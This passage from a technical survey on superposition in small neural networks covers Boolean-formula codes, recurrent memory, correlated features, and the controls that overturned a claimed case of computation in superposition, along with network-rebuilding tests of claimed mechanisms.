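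Real features also differ in frequency. Guo and colleagues let the probability of the i-th most frequent feature fall as i^(−ε). As ε increased, the loss fell and d* rose, because frequent features took up more of the space and training left rare ones until last. The transition stayed clear up to about ε = 1. At ε = 2 the lengths varied continuously, with no separate group of ignored features. Word frequencies in natural language fall with an exponent close to 1, near the edge of the range where the two-phase account works.

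Some evidence comes from outside toy models. Guo and colleagues cite Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model and found that, below a critical width of the same form, the error hit a floor. Research on scaling laws draws a related distinction between weak and strong superposition. But Guo and colleagues used no weight decay and leave open whether their results extend to other architectures and losses.

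### Codes for Boolean formulas

The toy model only has to return its inputs. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) varied the load on networks that compute logical formulas in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, to see whether gradient descent finds anything like the construction for pairwise ANDs that Adler and Shavit had designed by hand.

In feature channel coding, several neurons compute the same AND, as in the random-subset construction in the previous section. That set of neurons is the AND's code. Codes for different ANDs can overlap as long as no two share many neurons. A code appears in the weights as a set of neurons that each have a positive weight from every input of the AND.

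Adler and colleagues' introductory example has 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The output should be true when at least one of eight input pairs is active. After training, the two inputs of one pair both had positive weights on the same six neurons, and other pairs used overlapping sets of neurons. Adler and colleagues could often reconstruct the whole formula from the first-layer weights. They took the absolute values of the weights and matched each input with the input whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. When the network had enough training data to learn the formula well, this method almost always found every pair.

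The network shared neurons between pairs even though it had enough to give each pair two of its own. Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds overlapping codes because there are far more of them than non-overlapping ones. Shared neurons therefore don't prove that a network is short of neurons.

In the sweep, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on formulas with between 2 and 64 clauses. Each clause was an AND of four inputs, and the output was true if any clause was true. They used ten random formulas at each setting, with 20,000 examples per formula. All four inputs of a chosen clause were active in half the examples, and only three were active in the other half. Extra active inputs brought the total to between four and six, so the number of active inputs stayed low as the number of clauses increased.

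They then counted codes using only the signs of the weights. A clause gains one unit of code for each hidden neuron that pushes the output towards true and has positive weights on all four of the clause's inputs. With 4 clauses and 64 neurons, trained networks averaged 14 of these neurons per clause. This is far more than chance would produce, since the average would be 64 × 1/2 × 1/16 = 2 if half the neurons pushed towards true and half the weights were positive at random.

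The average fell as the formulas grew. About half the neurons push towards true and each has about 16 positive weights, which makes 8d positive weights in total. A code uses four of them per neuron, so C clauses can have about

8d / (4C) = 2d/C

coding neurons each. This gives two per clause when there are as many clauses as neurons. At all three network sizes, errors began to accumulate at about that point, when the average fell to between 1.5 and 2. The number of clauses with no coding neuron at all also rose closely in step with the error.

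The count is an imperfect measure of the mechanism. One positive weight can serve several clauses, so 2d/C isn't a strict maximum. With 64 neurons, random signs already give about two coding neurons per clause, the same level at which accuracy starts to fall, so the excess over random is more informative than the count. In a separate sweep with 64 clauses, networks of 128 neurons still had almost 1.7 times as many codes as random ones.

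Codes alone don't make a network accurate either. Adler and colleagues tracked 32-neuron networks as they trained on four clauses. The codes had settled by the second epoch (a pass through the training data), but the error was still around 55%. It disappeared only after the neurons that push towards false, which detect clauses that are only partly satisfied, had changed their own sign patterns.

Adler and colleagues conclude that the networks had no "Plan B" once there was no room for codes, but the weights changed before that point. As the number of clauses grew, patterns with three positive weights and one negative became slightly more common than random, which the researchers interpret as an approximation to a full code. At around 15 to 20 clauses, neurons that push towards true also began to lose their negative biases. In the 32- and 64-neuron networks this happened while accuracy was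 still high, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

The sweep shows that a mechanism can be present and readable at low load and then fail when the network runs out of capacity. The load at which this happens depends on clause size, since networks handled many more clauses when each had only two inputs. The sweep doesn't reach computation in superposition, because errors begin when the number of clauses roughly matches the number of neurons. It therefore provides little evidence about networks that compute far more functions than they have neurons.

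### Features that a network has to remember

A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries an internal state forward, faces a further kind of load. In its simplest form the state follows

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ,

where xₜ holds the current features, W their directions and A the rule for carrying the state forward. A feature that entered s steps ago now points along Aˢwᵢ. If the network has to report each input after a delay of τ steps, its state has to carry the features of τ + 1 time steps at once. Five features in two dimensions then produce 5 directions with no delay and 15 with a delay of two. The number of active contributions grows in the same way, although F and k at each step haven't changed.

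*Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies how trained recurrent networks arrange features. The networks were effectively linear on dense inputs, but on sparse inputs they used a space in which stored features cause no interference. Sharma and colleagues describe a phase transition between these regimes, marked by a change in the angles between features and a drop in the spectral radius of the recurrent weights, which governs how long old inputs persist.

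A ReLU output makes an interference-free space possible because it removes negative projections. A feature that isn't due to be output yet can sit where its projection onto every readout is negative, then turn towards its own readout at the right step. A network without memory can't do this, so a sweep over F and k in a one-step toy model can't reveal it. Experimenters who apply toy-model results to sequences also need to vary the delay.

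### When features occur together

Most of these sweeps activate features independently, which real data doesn't do. The opposed pair shows why this matters. Its only errors occur when both features are active, so its cost depends on the probability p₁₂ that they occur together. For two equally important features with values between 0 and 1, the pair is better than ignoring one of them when

p₁₂ < p − 3p²/4.

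The boundary at p = 0.57 applies only to independent features, for which p₁₂ = p². The condition always holds for features that never occur together, but it fails for features that always do, however rare they are.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that always or never occurred together. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together were perpendicular if there was room, and otherwise side by side. With two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the network made the features within each set almost perpendicular, so most of the overlap was between features from different sets. When only one set is active, all ten of its features can be active with almost no interference, which would not be possible if the features were independent.

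Correlated features merged when the network ran out of room to represent them separately. Elhage and colleagues put three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, with the two features of each pair always active together but at different strengths. Below about p = 0.05, the six features formed a hexagon. As p rose to 0.5, the pairs merged one after another, until the network stored only the combined strength of each pair. Its output still showed whether a pair was present but not how strong each feature was, so a test that checked only for presence would miss this failure.

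Prieto and colleagues point out that the collapse loses so much because the two strengths in each pair vary independently. If the features of real data mostly vary along a few shared patterns, combining them loses little. For example, two features that always have the same value x can share one dimension if each has a direction of length 1/√2. Each readout then gets x/2 from its own feature and x/2 from the other, which adds up to x. The contribution from the other feature is interference, and removing it would halve the readout.

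The same holds for any number of features whose values are combinations of at most d underlying patterns. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, then recovers every feature exactly with a linear readout, however many are active. Feature load overstates the difficulty in this case, since 1,000 features built from 50 patterns need only 50 dimensions. Weight decay favours the PCA solution because it needs a total squared length of only about one per dimension, while filtering out interference with a ReLU needs a direction of about unit length for every feature.

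Correlation also makes the learned arrangement more repeatable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports how well the overlaps between particular class directions agreed across ten training runs, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Correlated in pairs | Correlated globally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
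| 30 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

When inputs are globally correlated, the data mostly determines which classes end up close together. When they are uncorrelated, the choice is largely arbitrary, even if the overall shape is the same in every run. A finding that two particular features interfere may therefore reflect the random seed more than the task, unless the training data had realistic correlations.

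The transition from partial to full representation is more robust, at least to a simple kind of correlation. Guo and colleagues kept the average k fixed but let the number of active features vary more from input to input, without favouring any particular combination. The transition still occurred, but the critical width and the loss in the full-representation phase both rose. Inputs with far more active features than average cause extra interference, and inputs with fewer don't make up for it. At the extreme, where all features are active together or not at all, a single direction can record which.

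Sweeps over independent features therefore overstate the difficulty when features follow a few shared patterns, and understate it when the number of active features varies widely or overlapping features tend to occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure that, for binary features and directions of length 1, multiplies the overlap of two features by the probability that both are active. An overlap of 0.5 between features that occur together on 0.1% of inputs then counts for less than an overlap of 0.1 between features that occur together on 2%. Computing the measure for a trained network requires the inputs as well as the weights.

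## Ruling out other explanations of a good score

A network can score well under load for reasons unrelated to the mechanism researchers credit. This happened with a toy model that seemed to show computation in superposition. Three papers trace its history, and Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three, so much of the criticism came from inside the original team.

### Beating the naive loss

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, a feature load of 2. Each feature was active with probability p = 0.01, so one was active on average, and active values were spread evenly between −1 and 1. They built the model to test a method for decomposing a network's weights and called the task compressed computation. (The 2025 paper *Compressed Computation*, mentioned earlier, uses the name for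 a task with pairwise ANDs.)

With half as many neurons as features, the obvious approach is the naive solution, which gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. Its loss is easy to calculate. When an ignored feature is active, its value is negative half the time, and the correct output is then zero, which the network gets right by doing nothing. The other half of the time the value is spread between 0 and 1, and its mean square is 1/3. The expected squared error is therefore

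1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667

per ignored feature. The 50 features with their own neurons cost nothing, so the average over all 100 is 0.0833. Losses here are divided by p, so that they can be compared across densities.

The trained network had a lower loss than this, and its weights seemed to confirm that it used a better method. It treated all 100 features about equally and used several neurons for each. Braun and colleagues concluded that it performed more computations than it had neurons. However, computation in superposition should depend strongly on sparse inputs, and they suspected that their network depended on them less than expected. This is partly why they gave the task its own name.

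### An extra term in the labels

In this experiment, each of the 100 features had a fixed random direction of length 1 in a space with 1,000 dimensions. The network's input was the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value x. A residual connection carried this sum past the neurons and added it to their output. The network's output for each feature was the projection of this total onto the feature's direction. Because the residual connection delivers a copy of the input, the target for each feature was x + ReLU(x).

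Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, worked out what this leaves for the neurons to do. If W_E is the matrix whose columns are the random directions, the residual connection contributes W_EᵀW_E x to the output. This would equal x if the directions were perpendicular, but random directions overlap slightly. The neurons therefore have to supply

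x + ReLU(x) − W_EᵀW_E x = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E.

M has zeros on its diagonal, and every other entry is minus the overlap between two features' directions. If features 3 and 8 overlap by 0.03 and feature 8 has the value 1, the neurons' target for feature 3 shifts by −0.03. In 1,000 dimensions the overlaps are typically about 1/√1,000, or 0.032, in size. Each overlap is small, but every output has 99 of them, one for each other feature.

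The original experiment is therefore equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons, with no residual connection or embedding, on labels that contain an unintended linear term. The 0.0833 baseline is also wrong here, because it applies only to clean labels. On the mixed labels, the naive solution would also miss the term Mx, which adds about 99 × 0.001 / 3 = 0.033 to its loss. The total would be about 0.116. Bhagat and colleagues note that the naive solution would need adjusting for mixed labels, but keep 0.0833 as a reference line for comparison with the original paper.

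### Removing the term, scaling it and taking it away later

The rewritten task lets an experimenter change M alone. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. If it had been computing 100 ReLUs in superposition, setting M to zero should have made the task easier, because the labels were then clean.

They also replaced M with random numbers unrelated to any embedding. The advantage returned, and with a random symmetric matrix the results matched the original results almost exactly. They then trained networks with random entries whose standard deviation ranged from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell steadily until the standard deviation reached about 0.03, then rose. The overlaps in the original experiment, at 0.032, are very close to the best value. Braun and colleagues say they chose 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the baseline there,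 so this match is probably not just a coincidence. Smaller embeddings have larger overlaps and gave worse results.

When Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with the mixing term and then fine-tuned it without the term, its loss immediately went back to the naive level. This is evidence against the explanation that the mixing only helps gradient descent find the clever solution. If that were the case, the solution itself wouldn't depend on the term, and Braun and colleagues' network would keep its advantage on clean labels.

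The weights are further evidence that M explains the good score. Each neuron reads from one direction in feature space and writes to another, and both lie mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M has positive eigenvalues. The product of the two weight matrices preserves about 50 directions in feature space and strongly weakens the rest, with a sharp drop at around the fiftieth. Its entries correlate strongly with those of M.

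### Why the extra term makes the task easier

It seems odd that adding noise to the labels lowers the loss. A calculation for inputs with one active feature explains much of it.

For clean labels, the first case, setting each feature to 1 in turn and recording all 100 outputs gives a 100 × 100 table that should be the identity matrix. All the outputs come from the same 50 neurons, so the table has rank at most 50, and its smallest possible total squared error from the identity is 50. Multiplying this by 1/6, as before, and dividing by 100 features gives 0.0833, which is exactly the naive loss. Under squared error, a network that shares its neurons can therefore match the naive solution on these inputs but cannot do better.

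The mixing term lowers this limit. It makes the target larger along some directions and smaller along others, so 50 neurons can cover the half where it is larger and lose less on the rest. For overlaps of the original size, the same argument gives a limit of about 0.057. The best rank-50 table would also respond to an active feature at about 0.63 of the correct strength on average. Braun and colleagues measured an output of about 1.6 for an input of 1, where the target was 2. The residual connection supplies 1, so the neurons supplied about 0.6 of the remaining 1.

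The signs that seemed to support computation in superposition were not specific to it. A network that fits the 50 largest directions of the mixed target also treats all features about equally, spreads each one over several neurons and beats 0.0833.

The calculation has limitations. At p = 0.01 an active feature is alone on only 37% of the inputs where it appears, although Bhagat and colleagues found that networks trained with exactly one active feature behaved very similarly. The limit of 0.057 may also be unattainable, because a ReLU neuron can't have a negative output.

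### How strong the evidence is

Bhagat and colleagues did not fully reverse-engineer the network, but they constructed weights by hand from M alone, using a factorisation in which one of the two factors has no negative entries. These weights achieved a loss below 0.0833 for a range of sizes of M, and the curve had a similar shape to the trained networks' curve. But their loss was higher than the trained networks', and the weights were less sparse. M therefore explains where the advantage comes from better than it explains how the trained weights use it.

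Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs, without reported seeds or error bars. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later ran the most important control, training on clean labels, with ten random seeds at p = 0.02 in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Under squared error, the networks again learned half the features and ignored the rest. The standard deviation of the error across features was 0.999 times its mean, and an exact half-and-half split between perfectly learned and ignored features would give 1.

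In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, a separate group, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), trained 400 small networks under controlled conditions, with results that also fit. Training with squared error produced codes from which no linear rule could guarantee recovering every feature, even on the sparsest inputs.

Fifty neurons may still be able to compute 100 ReLUs approximately. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, their networks handled all 100 features on clean labels. The controls refute only the claim about the original network, and the rank calculation suggests that squared error was a poor choice for finding computation in superposition on this task.

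### Two solutions that look like one

Braun and colleagues' doubt about sparsity has a separate explanation. They tested each network only at the density it was trained on, so changing p changed both the weights and the test inputs. This mixes up the frozen and retrained designs described in the previous section.

Bhagat and colleagues separated the two by training networks at a range of densities, with the mixing term included, and testing each one across the whole range. They found two kinds of solution:

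| | Trained at p below about 0.05 | Trained at p above about 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Features served | all 100, each at around 70% strength | about 50, each close to full strength |
| Neurons per served feature | several | one |
| On sparse inputs | beats 0.0833 | constant loss per feature |
| On dense inputs | gets worse | beats 0.0833 |

The network trained on sparse inputs does worse on dense ones, and training at high density produces a different network. Both score well when tested at the density they were trained on, so a researcher who runs only those tests could easily conclude that one mechanism works at all densities.

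The dense solution also beats the naive loss, but it does so simply by approximating the average correct output of the features it ignores. That output is never negative and averages p/4, so always outputting p/4 would be better than outputting zero. The network has no bias terms to add a constant, but it can approximate one by giving each ignored output a small positive weight from every neuron. The sum of the neurons' outputs is fairly steady when many features are active, so it works almost like a constant, but when few are active it is usually close to zero and fluctuates too much to help.

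We can calculate how much this offset is worth if the 50 working neurons all contribute equally and the labels are clean:

| p | Loss of the naive solution | Loss with the best offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.081 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.053 |

Bhagat and colleagues built this network by hand, choosing the best offset for each density by experiment. It matched or beat the trained networks on dense inputs with clean labels. They didn't test it with the mixing term, though the trained networks' behaviour at high density seemed the same with or without it.

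At p = 1, the offset removes more than a third of the loss without computing any additional ReLUs, so the naive loss is too weak a baseline for dense inputs. At p = 0.02, however, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the offset lowered the naive solution's fourth-power loss by only about 7%, so the naive loss is an adequate baseline for sparse inputs.

### Probes that succeed on random networks

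Researchers often support a claim about mechanism with a probe, a simple readout trained to recover some quantity from a network's activations. The result about random networks in the first section showed that a probe can succeed on a quantity the network never uses.

For that result, Hänni and colleagues consider a wide layer of ReLU neurons with random, normally distributed weights and no biases. When few features are active, their readout recovers the AND of two features a and b in three steps:

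1. Split the neurons into those where a and b have weights of the same sign and those where the signs differ.
2. Average the outputs of each group.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

If only a is active, its weights are distributed in the same way in both groups, so the groups have equal average outputs and the difference between them is zero. If both features are active, their weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. The ReLU outputs only the positive sums, which are larger on average in the first group. With weights of standard deviation 1 and no other active features, the average outputs are about 0.80 and 0.33, a difference of 0.47.

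With 1,000 neurons, the random error in this difference is about 0.05, so the AND is easy to read. If there are 1,000 features, the same layer has about 500,000 such ANDs.

The effect is strongest at low load. At k = 10, the other eight active features add noise to every neuron. The difference shrinks to about 0.16 and its random error grows to about 0.12, so the difference is 1.4 times the error, compared with about nine times at k = 2. A probe tested on simple inputs is therefore especially likely to find functions that the network never learned.

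Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's finding that probes on language models can recover the XOR of two arbitrary concepts, which is true when exactly one of them is present. They likewise conclude that even a direction that explains 80% of the variance in a network's activations may not be strong evidence that the model uses the corresponding concept.

Probes can also score well because the property they predict correlates with simple features of the input. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Karvonen and colleagues probed a model trained on chess transcripts. Probes for castling rights scored 0.89 even on a randomly initialised model, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the transcript. A high score on the trained model would therefore be weak evidence that it had learned to track castling rights.

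*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and that researchers should test their findings against explicit alternatives. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a brain scan found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Findings about geometry need the same check, because Borobia and colleagues found that random directions come as close to the theoretical minimum of interference as codes that others had taken to be efficiently learned.

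### Controls for a claim about mechanism

Each control below rules out a particular alternative explanation, so which ones matter depends on the claim. The first seven are needed to claim that training produced a way to share neurons, while the last two matter most for a claim based on a probe.

| Control | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Calculate the baseline for the exact labels and density used | The baseline was too weak, or belonged to another task |
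| Train on a target that contains only the claimed function | The network gained by fitting something else in the labels |
| Vary the size of any extra term | The extra term was present but made no difference |
| Fine-tune the trained network without the extra term | The term only helped training find the solution |
| Report the error of each feature | A good average hid features that the network ignored |
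| Test every trained network at several densities | Two mechanisms looked like one |
| Repeat with several random seeds | The result came from an unusual run |
| Run the same probe on a random network of the same shape | The quantity was readable without any learning |
| Change the quantity inside the network and check the output | The quantity was readable but the network didn't use it |

Most of these controls are easy to run on a toy model. Training one network with M = 0 would have been enough to cast doubt on the original claim. But someone first had to notice M, which was easy to miss because the residual connection looked harmless. Bhagat and colleagues found it by writing out exactly what the neurons had to produce, which is worth doing before choosing controls.

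## Rebuilding a trained network from its claimed mechanism

The controls in the previous section can show that training produced a way of sharing neurons, but they don't identify it. To test a claimed mechanism, researchers can write it as a formula with a few free parameters, build a network from the formula, and compare its loss with the trained network's. If the rebuilt network does much worse, the formula leaves out something important. If it does almost as well, the formula accounts for the trained network's loss, but only at the loads tested.

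Tracing a few neurons by hand is a weaker check than rebuilding the network. Shi and colleagues describe a network that Elhage and colleagues trained to output the absolute values of sparse features, with fewer neurons than features. In one pattern, an active feature raised an unrelated output, and a second neuron pushed that output below zero, where the final ReLU removed the error. This explains the outputs that Elhage and colleagues followed, but doesn't show how much of the network's performance depends on such patterns.

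### Why the fourth power leads to shared neurons

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran the rebuild test on the compressed computation model from the previous section. They trained it on clean labels at p = 0.02, so k averages 2. The encoder weight matrix connects the 100 features to the 50 neurons, and the decoder weight matrix connects the neurons to the 100 outputs.

Training on the fourth power of the error led the network to handle all 100 features, but the exponent doesn't have to be 4. Every tested exponent above 2 (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8) spread the error about evenly across the features, whereas squared error gave the naive solution.

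One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1 under squared error, but a hundred times as much under the fourth power. Sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. For inputs with a single active feature of value 1, the naive solution makes an error of 1 on half of them and none on the rest, so its average loss is 0.5 in both cases.

Now suppose the network shares its neurons and each active feature comes out at strength g. A bound that Borobia and colleagues prove implies that, with 100 features and 50 neurons, the mean squared error on each of the 99 other outputs is at least g²/99. The total squared error is then at least (1 − g)² + g². If the errors on the other outputs are all the same size, the total fourth-power error is

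(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99.

This is smallest at g = 0.82, where it is about 0.006, roughly 90 times lower than the naive solution's 0.5. The trained network's outputs have an average strength of 0.81. The close match is partly luck, because the real errors aren't all the same size and many inputs have several active features. But the calculation explains why the network's outputs are too small, and why squared error doesn't lead to this solution. At g = 0.81, the squared error on these inputs is at least 0.69, worse than ignoring half the features.

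### The code and the swap test

The encoder's weights fall into two separate groups. Most are about −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. A feature's code is the set of neurons to which it has a large positive weight. Each code has 5 to 7 neurons, 5.5 on average, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features.

When one feature is active at 0.5, each neuron in its code receives 0.17 and every other neuron receives −0.01, which the ReLU sets to zero. The decoder then identifies the feature from the set of active neurons. If the feature is at −0.5, the neurons in its code receive a negative input and output zero, so the feature's output stays near zero, as the task requires.

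The decoder is nearly proportional to the encoder's pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing the encoder when no exact inverse exists. When each matrix is flattened into a vector, their cosine similarity is 0.996. Because the codes overlap little, the pseudoinverse reads each feature mainly from the neurons in its code.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a swap test to check whether the decoder identifies a feature by which neurons are active or by their exact values. They took the neuron outputs that feature i produces, placed them on the neurons in feature j's code, and ran the decoder. The largest output was feature j for every pair of features with codes of the same length, which shows that the decoder relies on which neurons are active.

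The test is easy, though, because only one feature is active, so no other feature is using its neurons at the same time. A harder version would swap one feature for another while eight others stay active, and check that the outputs for those eight don't change.

### Rebuilding the network from three numbers

The rebuild has four steps:

1. Mark each encoder weight as inside or outside a code.
2. Replace every weight inside a code with one number, a, and every other weight with another number, b.
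3. Set the decoder to a third number, c, times the pseudoinverse of the new encoder.
4. Choose a, b and c to minimise the fourth-power loss.

The formula is a large simplification of the trained network, which has 10,000 weights. It effectively has only two free parameters, because multiplying a and b by the same positive factor multiplies the neurons' outputs by that factor and divides the pseudoinverse by it, which leaves the result unchanged.

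However, the rebuilt network also copies the trained code, whose 5,000 yes-or-no entries could carry most of the information. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore also built networks from randomly generated codes. In some, every neuron belonged to the same number of codes. They reduced the overlaps by repeatedly picking two features and swapping one neuron between their codes, keeping the swap if the sum of squared overlaps didn't rise.

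The table gives each network's fourth-power loss as a multiple of the trained network's loss.

| Encoder | Decoder | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 1.00 |
| Trained | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.15 |
| Trained code, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained code, two values | Trained separately | 1.06 |
| Trained code, every weight fitted | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
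| Generated code with equal use of neurons and low overlap | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Generated code with neither property | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Naive solution with an offset | | about 26 |
| Naive solution | | about 28 |

A generated code with five neurons per feature works as well as the trained one, so which neurons are used hardly matters as long as the codes overlap little. The fourth-power loss also exaggerates differences in error size. After taking fourth roots, a loss 1.13 times as high corresponds to errors about 3% larger, and the naive solution's errors are about 2.3 times as large as the trained network's. By either measure, the formula explains most of the network's advantage over the naive solution.

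The claimed mechanism doesn't fully explain the trained network. The large encoder weights vary by about 17% around their mean, and forcing them to be equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codes tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the weights for a generated code that uses all neurons equally, the weights still varied by 15%, so unequal use can't be the whole cause. They don't know what else causes the variation, or what the small differences between the decoder and the pseudoinverse contribute.

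### What more active features would do to the code

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report the match between the rebuilt and trained networks only at p = 0.02. At that density, ten or more features are active on about one input in 30,000. If the rebuilt network's errors were three times as large on those inputs, each would count 81 times as much under the fourth power, but the average loss would still barely change. The factor of 1.13 is therefore almost no evidence about the match at k = 10.

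In the reported code, each feature uses 5.5 neurons, and each of those neurons also belongs to about ten other features' codes. That gives a feature about 55 overlaps with the 99 other features, or about 0.55 shared neurons per pair. With nine other features active, a feature's code would therefore have about five overlaps across its 5.5 neurons.

An overlap can raise or lower a neuron's output, because half of the active values are negative. For example, if a feature at 0.5 shares a neuron with another feature at 0.8, the second feature raises the neuron's input from 0.17 to 0.44. If the second feature is at −0.8, it lowers the input to −0.10 and the ReLU outputs zero, so positive and negative overlaps don't simply cancel.

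The next table extends this arithmetic. It treats the overlaps as random and ignores the small weights outside the codes.

| Other active features | Overlaps with a feature's code | Neurons in the code with no overlap | Neurons silenced, for a feature at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 90% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 81% | 5% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 66% | 9% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 39% | 16% |
| 19 | 10 | 14% | 25% |

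At p = 0.02, an active feature appears with two others on average, so most of its neurons respond only to it. At k = 10, most of its neurons also respond to at least one of the other nine active features. The table therefore shows that a network at k = 10 would have to work under conditions that were very rare in training. It can't show how accurate the outputs would be, because the pseudoinverse combines all 50 neurons and may correct some of the interference.

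There seems to be no published test of the rebuilt network at higher loads. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network ten times as large, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, and found that the error was again spread fairly evenly across features. They checked only this statistic, not the code itself. If p stayed at 0.02, about 20 features were active at once, but that may not have been a harder test, because at 5.5 neurons per code, 20 active features take up about 22% of the 500 neurons, the same share that two active features take up in the 50-neuron network. Borobia and colleagues trained networks under both losses at several widths and densities, but they measured the limits of linear readouts and did not rebuild the networks from a formula.

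The missing experiment would take little compute. One could freeze the trained and rebuilt networks, raise k from 2 to 20, and compare their outputs on each input, since two networks can have the same loss but make different mistakes. Training new networks at higher densities would then show whether the codes still appear and whether they become shorter.

### A dense circuit where theory proposed a sparse one

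Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider their network an example of the sparse random codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed, although that theory concerned pairwise ANDs. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained networks on pairwise ANDs, and they learned something different from those codes. The task was to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and exactly three active inputs. Each input is fed in on its own, and a separate linear readout recovers the 4,950 ANDs from the neurons. Most pairs have no active member, so Newgas weighted the loss to make the groups of pairs with zero, one and two active members count equally.

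In the design by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron connects to only a small share of the inputs, but in the trained networks every neuron connected to all of them. Each neuron's weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value.

To see how this can compute an AND, take two inputs and sort the neurons into groups by their weights on them. Group A has the positive weight on both, group C has the negative weight on both, and groups B1 and B2 have one of each. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the neurons' outputs are:

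| Active inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly the AND. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but the dense readout averages this noise over the whole layer, while the sparse one averages over only the few neurons that connect to both inputs. Newgas estimates that the variance of the dense readout grows as k²/d and that of the sparse one as k/(√d (log F)²), so the dense circuit should be better when few inputs are active and the sparse one when many are. Newgas presents this argument as approximate and does not prove it. If the estimates are right, going from three to ten active inputs would take about 11 times as many neurons to keep the noise the same.

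The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Hänni and colleagues, which is about very large networks. Their formula sets the share of connections to (log F)²/√d. With F = 100 and d = 1,000, this share is 0.67 using natural logarithms, which isn't sparse, or 1.4 using base-2 logarithms, which is impossible.

Hänni and colleagues also had a dense design, the layer of random weights described in the previous section. Its readout has the same form as A + C − B1 − B2. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a forum version of the work, Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, which made the loss worse by only a constant factor. Many different sets of first-layer weights would give a good score, so a low loss from a rebuilt network would not show that the two-valued pattern is what matters.

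Newgas did vary the load by training new networks. With about ten or more active inputs, some networks no longer learned the circuit, especially those with 100 neurons or fewer. Some of them instead output roughly 0.4 times the number of active inputs in the pair, which gives 0, 0.4 or 0.8. A threshold of 0.6 would turn these values into correct ANDs, even though the neurons no longer compute ANDs. A test that only checks thresholded outputs could therefore miss the change. When Newgas mixed different numbers of active inputs in one training run, the weights also no longer split cleanly into two values.

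### Two ways to recognise a famous name

A trained network can also mix the mechanism researchers expect with one they don't. Two researchers built a network by hand to recognise the names of eight famous athletes, then trained another on the same task. The input is a first name and a last name, and the network should output "famous" only if both belong to the same person.

The handmade network has six neurons, each with a list of four athletes. A neuron adds 1 if the first name is on its list and 1 if the last name is, then subtracts 1, with negative results set to 0. Each athlete is on three lists, and the network outputs "famous" if the neurons' total is above 2.5. "Peyton Manning" scores 3, while "Peyton Ruth" scores 2 because Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth share two lists. The number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the number of athletes, so 12 neurons are enough for 64 names.

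A couple of neurons in the trained network, which also had six, worked like this. Others formed pairs that relied on cancellation. Each first name has a score, such as +2 for Peyton, and the matching last name has the opposite score, −2 for Manning. The scores cancel for a correct name and leave a remainder for a wrong one. One neuron in each pair detects positive remainders and the other detects negative ones, and both count against "famous". The researchers then built a second network that uses only cancellation. It needs two neurons for any number of athletes, as long as no first or last name appears twice.

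Both handmade networks answer every question correctly, so comparing accuracy cannot show which mechanism the trained network uses. The researchers found the mixture by looking at the weights.

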